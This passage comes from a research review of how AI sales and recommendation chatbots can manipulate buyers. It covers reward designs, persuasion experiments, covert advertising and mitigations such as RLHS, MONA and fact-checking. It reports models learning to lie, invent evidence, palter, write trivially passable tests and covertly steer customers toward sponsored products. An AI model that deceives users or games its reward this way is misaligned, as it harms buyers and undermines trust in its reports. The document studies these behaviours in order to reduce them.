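| SAPIENT | No | Acceptance of an item from her record | No |
| RTCP | Her replies don't affect the reward | Timely mention of the target, smooth changes of topic | No |
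| GDP-Zero | Yes | Her estimated willingness to donate | Yes |
| T-EPL | Yes, easily | Her estimated chance of accepting the target | Yes |
| MASP | Yes, with some resistance | The shift in her beliefs and intentions | Yes |

Most of MASP's reward is the change in the user's state of mind, so influence is part of the goal, not just a means to it. That makes MASP the planner most like the Old Bailey prosecutor. Rewarding its simulated users for rational replies should make some crude tricks less effective, but an invented statistic about the charity could still seem like a good reason.

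GDP-Zero can't develop a habit through training because it isn't trained, but its search makes a similar selection within each conversation by picking the wording with the highest value. If a made-up figure about children's lives got a better response from the simulated donor than a true one, the search would tend to choose it. Yu and colleagues didn't check the chatbot's claims for accuracy, so nobody knows how often this happened.

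That last step is an inference, as is much of the case against planners. Experiments have shown that training on gameable ratings can produce lies and targeting, and that training on belief change can produce invented evidence. None of them trained a product recommender with tree search on persuadable customers and then counted its false claims. I would be surprised if such a planner avoided false claims without any check on them, because its reward would closely match the one in the Old Bailey experiment. The case that planners can cause lasting changes in taste is weaker, because the main evidence is a simulated news reader whom the researchers had programmed to become more partisan.

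### Would it work on real customers?

Simulated users may be much easier to exploit than people. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always fails, and they ran no experiments with real users. They reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough for a system to learn manipulation. Data from real conversations make such a minority plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations that the researchers had flagged as likely to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions.

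One in 300 is well below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested, and a vulnerable user doesn't necessarily reward bad advice. The effect in their experiment showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell, but they didn't establish how small a group would still be worth targeting. A tactic that works only on simulated users can still harm real ones. A chatbot that has learned to call every phone waterproof will keep saying so to real customers, even if most of them don't believe it.

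A second objection is that a business that manipulates its customers loses their trust. In the two-turn example, suppose the woman might resent the superhero pitch and leave before the second week. With a discount factor of 0.95, the documentary is the better choice if the chance of her leaving is above about 8%. Planning further ahead can therefore discourage manipulation as well as encourage it.

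But the system can learn this only if its reward includes the loss. For most of the planners in this report, the reward covers only the conversation itself, which ends before the customer has used what she bought. Some simulators do let users leave early. *TRACER* (2026) describes one that gives the user an intent score at each turn and ends the conversation when she buys, drops out or runs out of turns. That would penalise a chatbot for annoying people, but not for a lie they discover a month later. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict than immediate reactions.

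Some customers never discover the lie. In the Claude study, most users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still said they believed it, rather than expressing regret. People who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot were more likely to say in the conversation that they regretted it. The threat of lost trust probably protects customers better from a phone that breaks than from a sponsored book when they never hear about its better-reviewed rival.

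The third objection is that shopping conversations are too short for much manipulation. This is a good reason to doubt that they cause lasting changes in taste. The news recommender needed about 15 articles to profile and polarise a reader, while many product conversations last five turns or fewer. Williams and colleagues also found no clear increase in harm when they extended conversations from one or two turns to as many as ten, though they blame unstable training and expect to see an increase with better methods.

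Keeping conversations short does much less to prevent deception. The booking assistant learned to lie in two turns, and the prosecutor invented evidence in three. Short conversations can also be part of a long relationship. A shop's chatbot that remembers its customers could talk to the same customer every week for a year. If its reward counted all her purchases, it would have more chances to change her tastes than the news recommender had.

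## How far can a sales chatbot sway real buyers?

Simulated customers may give in too easily, so claims about persuasion need tests with people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people in the United States to choose an e-book. When a chatbot had instructions to push certain books, 61% of people chose one of them, compared with 22% when an ordinary search page listed such books first.

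### The bookshop experiment

All the participants read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week. They chose from 5,495 titles on Goodreads lists of the best books since 2010, with an average Kindle price of $7.40, and expected to receive the book they picked. After the experiment, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid cash instead.

A fifth of the books people saw were "sponsored". Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, they were on average as good and relevant as the rest, and a reader who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

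| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

About 400 people used each version. The chat format alone made little difference, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. With neutral descriptions, about 73 people in 100 chose an unsponsored book, and persuasion led 34 of those 73, nearly half, to choose a sponsored one instead.

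Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate with the persuasive chatbot was nearly triple the rate on the search page. The search page is a weak baseline, because its promoted positions had almost no effect. The neutral chatbot is a better comparison, because it differs from the persuasive one only in its instructions.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models. With plain persuasion, the share of sponsored choices ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B in between. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one company's model. Only about 80 people used each model, and none of the differences was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the experiment was too small to rank the models. Newer models may behave differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, mostly ignored the hidden sales goals in the tests by Jiang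 and colleagues.

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they may have helped somewhat. Even with them, the share of sponsored choices was 28.6 points higher than with the neutral chatbot. The versions with and without labels ran about two weeks apart in separate studies, so the groups weren't strictly random samples of the same pool. But the recruitment and the task were the same, so a large distortion is unlikely.

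### Who noticed the steering

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the percentage of those named books that were sponsored, so someone who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. Anyone who noticed nothing scores 0%.

| | Reported bias | Named books that were sponsored | Average detection score |
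|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The scores are low mainly because few people noticed anything. Those who noticed a persuasive chatbot usually named the right books. On the search page, people who reported bias did little better than guessing, so a report of bias doesn't always mean that someone recognized the promotion.

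With labels, only 40% of people reported bias, even though the researchers had told them all in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and had marked which ones. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that open promotion doesn't count as bias. Either way, the score of 35% doesn't measure how many people saw the labels.

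Salvi and colleagues worry most about hidden persuasion, because it still changed choices and hardly anyone noticed it. But their results suggest it was harder to notice largely because the pitch was milder and persuaded fewer people, rather than because it was better disguised. Compared with the neutral chatbot, plain persuasion led about 34 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book and about 12 more to report bias. Hidden persuasion led about 14 more to choose one and 4 more to report bias. Both versions therefore gained about three sponsored choices for each extra person who reported bias.

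### How the models persuaded

The researchers listed eleven tactics, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less so. Three language models then checked every book description in the persuasive conversations for these tactics, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. On a sample of 75 descriptions, the models' labels closely matched those of two human coders.

With plain persuasion, the chatbots used extra praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often and used popularity as a selling point 33 points more often. They gave unsponsored books caveats, such as "not for everyone", 55 points more often, and flat descriptions that read like a genre label 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

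Caveats about unsponsored books predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did. In the researchers' statistical model, a reader's chance of choosing a sponsored book was about 21 percentage points higher if the chatbot added a caveat to every unsponsored book and no sponsored ones than if it treated the books alike, with the other tactics held equal. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of unsponsored books and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise was not significantly linked to choice.

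These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each conversation. A reader with a vague request may give the chatbot more room to find fault with the rival books and may also be easier to steer. We also can't conclude that praise doesn't work, because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, which left few conversations without praise for comparison. A follow-up experiment could separate the effects of the two tactics by telling some chatbots only to praise the sponsored book and others only to cast doubt on its rivals.

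The hidden version fits the same pattern. Its chatbots almost stopped describing rivals flatly (the gap fell from 42 points to 8), and they used fewer caveats and personal appeals. These changes in tactics statistically accounted for 57% of the drop in sponsored choices. Labels hardly changed what the chatbots wrote, except that the chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The chatbot rarely made provably false claims. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue could neither confirm nor rule out, such as that critics consider a book a landmark, were 43 percentage points more common. Some of these may be true, since the training data for language models includes a lot about popular books. The trained prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment was much less honest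 than this chatbot.

So these chatbots mostly worked like the bookshop's bot, which praises a sponsored history book and says only that a competing one "covers the same period". A test that looks only for false statements would miss most of this behavior, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

### Conviction, or equally good books?

The researchers also offered everyone a choice between keeping the book and taking a $1 bonus. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

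| | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Switched from book to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people |
| Hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people |

None of the differences in the first column was significant. Salvi and colleagues argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily taken the dollar. Since the people it persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, the researchers conclude that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction".

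Readers could have made these choices without strong conviction. All the books came from a list of favourites and closely matched the reader's request, and the sponsored ones were chosen at random. A reader whom the chatbot moved from one such book to another would usually lose little, and would have no particular reason to prefer a dollar to the new book.

Most participants also cared little about the book they had chosen. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that typically sold for around $7, and in a pilot with a $2 bonus almost everyone took the cash. People with such mild preferences are easy to steer toward a different book. The offer measures whether they valued the book at more than a dollar, but not whether they would have chosen it after reading fair descriptions of all five.

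The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for the difference between persuasion and search runs from 4.7 points fewer books kept to 13.8 points more. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests shopping agents in simulation, describes the result more cautiously, as no significant decline in that one measured outcome.

After the explanation, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions. That share is of everyone, including the majority who had already taken the cash, so the drop was larger among people who had kept their book. In the plain persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now gave it up (17%), compared with 10 of about 133 in the search page group (8%). Some of those who switched may have been annoyed at the deception without changing their minds about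 the book. The share also fell by 3.2 points in the group with the neutral chatbot, which hadn't tried to persuade anyone.

However, participants couldn't exchange their book for one of its rivals. A reader who now suspected that the chatbot had undersold a better book could only take the dollar. Letting people swap after showing them the publisher's description of each book would have tested their conviction more directly.

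The experiment is evidence against the idea that persuasion left people with books they didn't want. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence that the book suited them averaged 3.79 with plain persuasion and 3.85 with search. But equally good books and weak preferences would be enough to explain these results, so it remains unproven that the persuasion convinced people.

Chatbots can also steer people when one option is better than the other. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their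 choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

This experiment shows a harm that the bookshop one couldn't, because nobody benefits from a fund that is worse in every respect, while a reader may be equally happy with either of two novels. People may be easy to sway when choosing funds, though, because many find them hard to compare and have few preferences of their own.

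### Adverts inside ordinary answers

People who ask a general chatbot for a meal plan have less reason to expect a sales pitch than the bookshop's customers, who knew they were shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) with 179 people, who spent about half an hour on writing and planning tasks and thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. The study later appeared in a computing journal as *Ads That Talk Back*.

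For about two-thirds of the participants, the chatbot put advertising in its answers. It built a profile of the user from the conversation, identified the current topic, picked one of ten relevant products at random and mentioned it wherever it fitted. About half of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link below the answers that contained advertising.

Between 67% and 88% of people shown adverts, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed Coursera and LinkedIn came up because they are popular and trustworthy. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and a handful clicked it. Around 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

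Among people who used GPT-4o, those who received unlabelled adverts rated the answers as more credible and helpful than did those who received none. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings mean little. When the researchers raised the subject of advertising, many participants called it intrusive or manipulative. The adverts also made some of the output worse. For example, one cover letter for a teacher included a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva.

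In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a popular account of the study, Tang and Shin (2026) write that chatbots could easily be used for covert advertising to manipulate people. The study supports the claim that such adverts are easy to miss. But it measured opinions, not purchases, so it can't show how much the adverts would increase sales.

The labels failed for different reasons in the two experiments. In the study by Tang and colleagues, many people overlooked a small link. In the bookshop experiment, participants received a warning before they started, and most still chose a sponsored book. Making a label easier to see would therefore solve only part of the problem.

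A chatbot may also raise spending when nobody has paid for its recommendations. *The price of advice*, by Zac and Gal, studied how conversational recommenders affect real purchases in a laboratory, with further tests of the models. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, shoppers who used chatbots bought established brands at higher prices, with no clear gain in quality. The article attributes this to the logic of the algorithms. To measure the effect of its sales instructions, a company should therefore compare its chatbot with the same model without those instructions, and also with ordinary search.

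Better writing probably explains only a small part of a chatbot's influence. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 800 people compared adverts made by AI and by humans that used the same psychological principles, and chose the AI version 59% of the time. In an earlier study with 400 people, where the adverts targeted personality traits, people chose the two about equally often. These were fixed adverts, and nobody bought anything. An advertiser who writes a fixed advert has no control over what the shop says about competing products. The bookshop's chatbot described all five books, and how it presented the other four was closely associated with what people chose.

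### Do shoppers follow the advice in practice?

*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products that shopping assistants suggested. This finding is a useful check on results from simulated users who accept almost any suggestion.

A chatbot can steer buyers strongly even if they reject most of its suggestions. Each catalogue search in the bookshop brought up five books and each person took one, so everyone rejected at least 80% of the suggestions. But the persuasive chatbot still got most people to choose a sponsored book. To measure influence, we need to know which product people would have picked with a neutral assistant, and we can't learn that from a rejection rate.

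Better evidence against a large effect comes from a survey by the vendor Product.ai, in which 86% of people who shop with AI said they check its recommendation against another source (*Customers Using AI to Shop but Seeking Verification*, Business Journal Daily). Salvi and colleagues had asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Real customers could find the reviews that a chatbot left out, so its influence may be weaker in practice, especially on expensive purchases. Few people are likely to do much research before buying a $7 book, even if they say in a survey that they check recommendations.

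Other surveys fit the finding about caveats. According to EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility*, half of people who shop with AI say they have decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns, and 12% say this happens often. Half also say they at least sometimes switch from their usual brand on an assistant's recommendation. These answers are self-reported, and some of the concerns were surely justified, but the results suggest that a shop's chatbot could do real damage to a competitor by raising a few doubts about its products.

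The experiment may have overstated the effect a chatbot would have in a real shop, because participants weren't spending their own money and choosing an e-book is a small decision. It may also have understated the effect, because the sponsored books were random, while a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them. Salvi and colleagues tested only one session, and returning customers could come to trust the chatbot more or grow suspicious of it.

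### What shopping assistants do now

EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites a February 2026 survey of 1,035 US adults in which 63% had used AI for product research, up from 49% a year earlier. Amazon's assistant Rufus, now called Alexa for Shopping, is built into its online store, and Google adds AI summaries to its search results.

Perplexity began experimenting with adverts in 2024, and Microsoft introduced them to Copilot a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). By January 2026, adverts were also appearing in Rufus and increasingly in Google's AI Mode. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of adverts and AI "unsettling", but the company announced in 2026 that it was testing adverts in ChatGPT, as cited by Salvi and colleagues.

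The form of the advertising matters more than its presence. If a company shows a paid product next to an answer the model wrote without regard to the sponsor, the results for the neutral chatbot are the best guide, and it did little better than search. If the sponsor's interests shape the answer, the results for the persuasive versions are more relevant. An outsider may struggle to tell which a company is doing, because both can produce a pleasant recommendation for the same product.

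It is also hard to tell whether a company's assistant plans its sales talk over several turns. Schneier on Security and EMARKETER describe where adverts appear and how people use the assistants, but not how an assistant chooses its next question. A shop could use a planner like T-EPL without its customers being able to tell it from an ordinary chatbot.

The chatbots in the bookshop and in the study by Tang and colleagues were general language models that followed written instructions. They did not use tree search and had not been trained with a reward for each sale. The results therefore show what a prompt can do, but not how much a planner trained by search would add. The charity trial of GDP-Zero did test a planner on real people, but it was small and measured intentions instead of donations, and GDP-Zero searches without any training.

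The bookshop result makes a planner less necessary for sellers, since chatbots given only written instructions persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. Training might add most when the seller wants to avoid notice. The chatbots that hid their intent lost a third of their sponsored choices, and a system might win some of them back by learning from thousands of conversations which remarks sell a book without arousing suspicion. Researchers could test this by comparing a trained planner with the prompted chatbots in the same bookshop, counting each one's sponsored choices, caveats about rivals, and false claims.

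## What reduces the risk of manipulation?

"Sponsored" labels did little in the bookshop, so a company that wants an honest sales chatbot needs to do more than add labels. It can first change the reward used in training, then restrict the planner and check the chatbot's wording. Buyers can use their own tools, and auditors can test whether a sponsor still affects the advice.

### Changing the reward

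A system that earns a reward for every acceptance can gain by making a customer easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove that gain by judging each item against more than the user's current tastes. In slightly simplified notation, their score for each turn is

$$\hat r(u_t, x_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0, x_t) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{nat}}, x_t)$$

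Here $\hat r(u, x)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with tastes $u$. The user's current tastes are $u_t$, her initial tastes are $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ are the tastes she would have developed "naturally", which the researchers approximate with a recommender that picks at random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two extra terms count.

In the earlier example, a film chatbot could turn a documentary lover into a superhero fan. With a discount factor of 0.95, the plan that changed her tastes scored 1.25 and the plan that served them scored 1.17. If the designer adds a second score, based on how likely she was at the start to accept each film, the superhero plan gains 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.59, and the documentary plan gains another 1.17. The totals are then 1.84 and 2.34, so the documentary plan now scores higher.

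Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, with equal weights on all three terms.

| Items scored by | Planner without penalty | Planner with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to their original tastes. The experiment's design partly explains this result, because the researchers trained the second planner on the same scores they used to judge it. They also designed the simulation so that a planner would benefit from shifting users' tastes.

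A company can't observe real customers' tastes, so it would need a model of how those tastes lead to choices. It would also have to predict how tastes would change under a system nobody has used yet, and how they would have changed without one. Carroll and colleagues trained a network to make these estimates from records of past choices. The network ranked the planners correctly, but it gave one unpenalised planner a total score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem. The penalty also doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so it would discourage the chatbot from introducing the woman to superhero films even if she ended up loving them.

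Another approach is to reward the chatbot for how satisfied the customer is after she finds out what she bought. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shopping task in which a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products meet it. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, but in RLHS she first learns whether the product met her requirement. The method simulates this outcome without using anything the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

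Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in each way. Straight after the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary training and 3.69 for RLHS. Once they knew the outcome, the rating for ordinary training fell to 2.65, while the rating for RLHS barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with ordinary training and 23% with RLHS.

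This is the best evidence for any change to the reward, because it comes from people and the difference is large. But the chatbots gave pre-written answers in only ten scenarios, and each requirement had a clear answer. It is much harder to simulate whether a reader will enjoy a history book. A customer can also learn that her phone is waterproof without learning that a cheaper one was too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as the loss when a chosen option turns out worse than one the person gave up, which would cover this case. To use this definition, a shop would have to estimate how much the customer would have liked a product she never tried.

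Real feedback is scarce. The video app Kuaishou trains its ranking partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", as Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it less than 2% of the time, so Kuaishou gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. People also answer while the video is playing, so even this system doesn't measure later regret. A news platform that sent its readers weekly surveys got very few responses, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025).

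A company could instead penalise its system for leaving users with false beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between the facts about, for example, a house for sale and what the buyer believes after each of the seller's messages. This measure can catch omissions, because a buyer who wrongly assumes there is a garage counts as misled even if the seller never mentioned one. Training against deception produced a model that deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models. However, the buyers were language models, and the method needs a complete list of facts to compare beliefs with, which a shop has for phones but hardly has for novels.

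### Restricting the planner

Forbidding a move is technically easy, since a tree search can drop that branch. Yu and colleagues did this when they removed personal stories from GDP-Zero's options. The effect of such bans on manipulation is largely untested. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) names emotional appeals and time pressure as risky and proposes that a human approve every message, but leaves safer strategies to future work. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuasion agent, but adding ethical constraints "remains future work". Banning types of move would still leave a large gap, because a planner restricted to logical appeals can base one on an invented fact.

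More evidence supports limiting look-ahead. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a greedy recommender with no penalty also shifted people's tastes, but less than the planner did. Its items scored 1.99 by users' original tastes, compared with −0.08 for the planner and 6.21 for the planner with the penalty. However, a greedy system skips useful questions, such as the one about the town in the fifty-restaurant example, which earned 0.11 less than recommending at once.

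Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way around this. Their system optimises only the next step, but an overseer adds a reward for steps that look useful for the future:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left(r^I(s_t, \pi(s_t)) + r^A(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right)$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. If the overseer valued the question about the town at more than 0.11, the system would ask it. The system would have no incentive to spend a week praising superhero films unless the overseer approved of that too.

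Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on coding, loan decisions and a simple grid game, but not on recommendation. In the coding task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote much better programs. MONA can't prevent a trick that earns its reward in a single step, such as flattery or the booking assistant's lie. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems because it may reduce performance too much. It also works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, which makes it awkward to combine with a reward for later satisfaction. A shop could perhaps treat each conversation as one step and reward the chatbot for how that purchase turned out but not for any later ones, though nobody seems to have tried this.

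A company can also keep its commercial aims from influencing which products the system recommends and how it describes them. The closest test is the neutral chatbot in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. It placed sponsored books first in a row that customers could swipe through, but kept the books' original descriptions. People chose the sponsored books about as often as on the search page, and less than half as often as when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Paid placement did little harm when the sponsor had no influence over how the books were described. However, the sponsored books were as relevant as the others, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a sponsor pays to promote a worse product.

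Telling a model to be fair is a weaker safeguard than keeping the list of sponsors from the model that writes the recommendation. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had models act as the booking assistant of a travel site with airline sponsors. GPT-4o recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative in 45% of trials. When the site's instructions told it to serve only the customer, it still did so in 26%.

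The separation has to cover the questions as well, which matters especially for planners. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a language model chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 simulated shopping tasks after neutral questions, and in 70% after questions targeted to favour it. The targeted questions left the simulated customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A phone shop could do the same by asking only about the camera, if that is its sponsored phone's only strength. The customer would answer sincerely, and the recommendation would match the answers.

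### Checking the words

A language model can also misdescribe a product even when no sponsor is involved. *Beyond Persuasion* (Qin, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy. The paper's system, PC-CRS, tries to keep a recommendation persuasive while checking that it is true. It needs no training and works in four steps.

After picking a film, the system looks up facts about it in a database and chooses one of six strategies. It can explain how the film fits the user's tastes, appeal to emotion through the plot, stress the benefits of watching it, cite evidence such as awards, point to other viewers' ratings, or open with one impressive fact and build on it. A language model then drafts an explanation using that strategy, and a critic compares the draft's claims with the facts. The critic doesn't see the conversation, so the user's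 preferences can't bias its check. If it finds an error, the model revises the draft, at most twice.

Qin and colleagues tested PC-CRS with simulated users and had GPT-4o score the explanations. For credibility, it rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation agreed with the facts. For persuasiveness, it rated how much it wanted to watch the film after reading only the title ($i_{\text{pre}}$), after the explanation ($i_{\text{post}}$) and after the full facts ($i_{\text{true}}$):

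$$\text{Persuasiveness} = 1 - \frac{i_{\text{true}} - i_{\text{post}}}{i_{\text{true}} - i_{\text{pre}}}$$

If the title gets 2, the explanation 3 and the full facts 4, the score is 0.5, or 50%.

| | PC-CRS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| ReDial: credibility | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| ReDial: persuasiveness | 82.12 | 76.77 |
| OpenDialKG: credibility | 4.20 | 3.85 |
| OpenDialKG: persuasiveness | 82.16 | 79.64 |

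So checking the facts didn't make the system less persuasive than its rivals. GPT-4o's ratings agreed moderately with those of human judges, with correlations of 0.59 for the wish to watch a film and 0.62 for credibility. But the persuasiveness formula gives overselling a film a higher score than describing it accurately. In the example above, an explanation that raised the rating to 5 would score 150%. Penalising any gap between $i_{\text{post}}$ and $i_{\text{true}}$, in either direction, would fix this.

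The aims of credibility and persuasiveness also sometimes conflicted. When Qin and colleagues had the model revise middling explanations further, credibility kept rising but persuasiveness could fall, because the model often just deleted the false claim.

Qin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the false claims. In InterCRS, a rival system, the less credible explanations shared more words with what the user had said and fewer with the facts about the film. They conclude that models misdescribe items to match the user's wishes, for example by telling someone who asks for humour that a thriller is funny. This is plausible and fits the Old Bailey and booking experiments, where models also said whatever earned approval. But PC-CRS's explanations echoed the user even more than InterCRS's did and were more accurate, so echoing the user is harmless if the model also sticks to the facts.

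A fact-checker of this kind can't catch a misleading selection of true statements. The bookshop's bot would pass every check despite its faint praise for the sponsored book's rival. Stressing the positive side is even one of PC-CRS's six strategies.

Such selection may become more common as companies train against open lies. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Training two small models for user satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8% in a shopping test. Paltering also became the most harmful of the four behaviors studied. The estimated amount by which it lowered the customer's score rose from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where a product that fails her requirement scores −1 and the best possible purchase scores 1. Unverified claims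 lowered her score by 0.53. To catch paltering, a checker has to compare what the customer believes with all the relevant facts, including those about competing products.

### Tools for the buyer

Customers can reduce this risk themselves. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the traveller's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o together.

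The paper's title overstates the table's effect. A different request, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight but no table, cut the rate on the open models to 2.4%. Most of the benefit probably comes from giving the model a clear rule. Asking it to act as an independent adviser, which gives no rule, left the rate at 20.1%. A traveller can easily ask for the cheapest flight, but someone looking for a good history book has no such rule to give.

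The people most at risk may also be the least likely to make such requests. When a user described serious money trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues didn't test their requests in that setting, where they argue that only safety training would help.

Permanent controls would spare people having to remember the right words. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, designed sliders that set how much a recommender uses someone's searches, age or friends' activity, and a diary that shows people how their actions change what they see. They interviewed 19 people about a mock-up but didn't measure whether the controls reduced manipulation. Sliders might weaken a sales agent like CSI, which used customer profiles to push people to spend over their budgets. They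 would do less against a chatbot that infers the same information from the conversation.

Controls can also backfire if the system learns from them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a campaign meant to promote social good gave the recommender new information about its users and inadvertently made the platform more engaging. Similarly, if users can click a button to stop a chatbot from selling, the chatbot could learn from those clicks which customers need a subtler pitch, unless the company keeps the clicks out of the training data.

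A buyer could also use her own AI assistant to deal with the shop's chatbot. The assistant could request the whole catalogue, ignore flattery and apply her criteria to every product. This is promising in principle, but there seems to be no published test of whether it protects buyers. The assistant could also become a target. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies services that deliver adverts to AI agents instead of people, and cites earlier work on attacks that reach web agents through adverts. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows how to test an agent's loyalty. In one task, the agent must move every item rated below 4.2 out of a shopping cart that contains a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. If the agent leaves the umbrella in the cart and reports that it has finished, the tester has clear evidence of disloyalty.

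### Testing with and without a sponsor

Most shopping requests are harder to check than the one for an umbrella. For these, an auditor can run the same conversation twice, once with a sponsor and once without, and see whether the advice changes. *TourMart* (2026) uses paired comparisons to audit travel agents for steering influenced by commissions. It also checks for refusals, repeated templates and other faults, so the auditor doesn't mistake a broken reply for steering.

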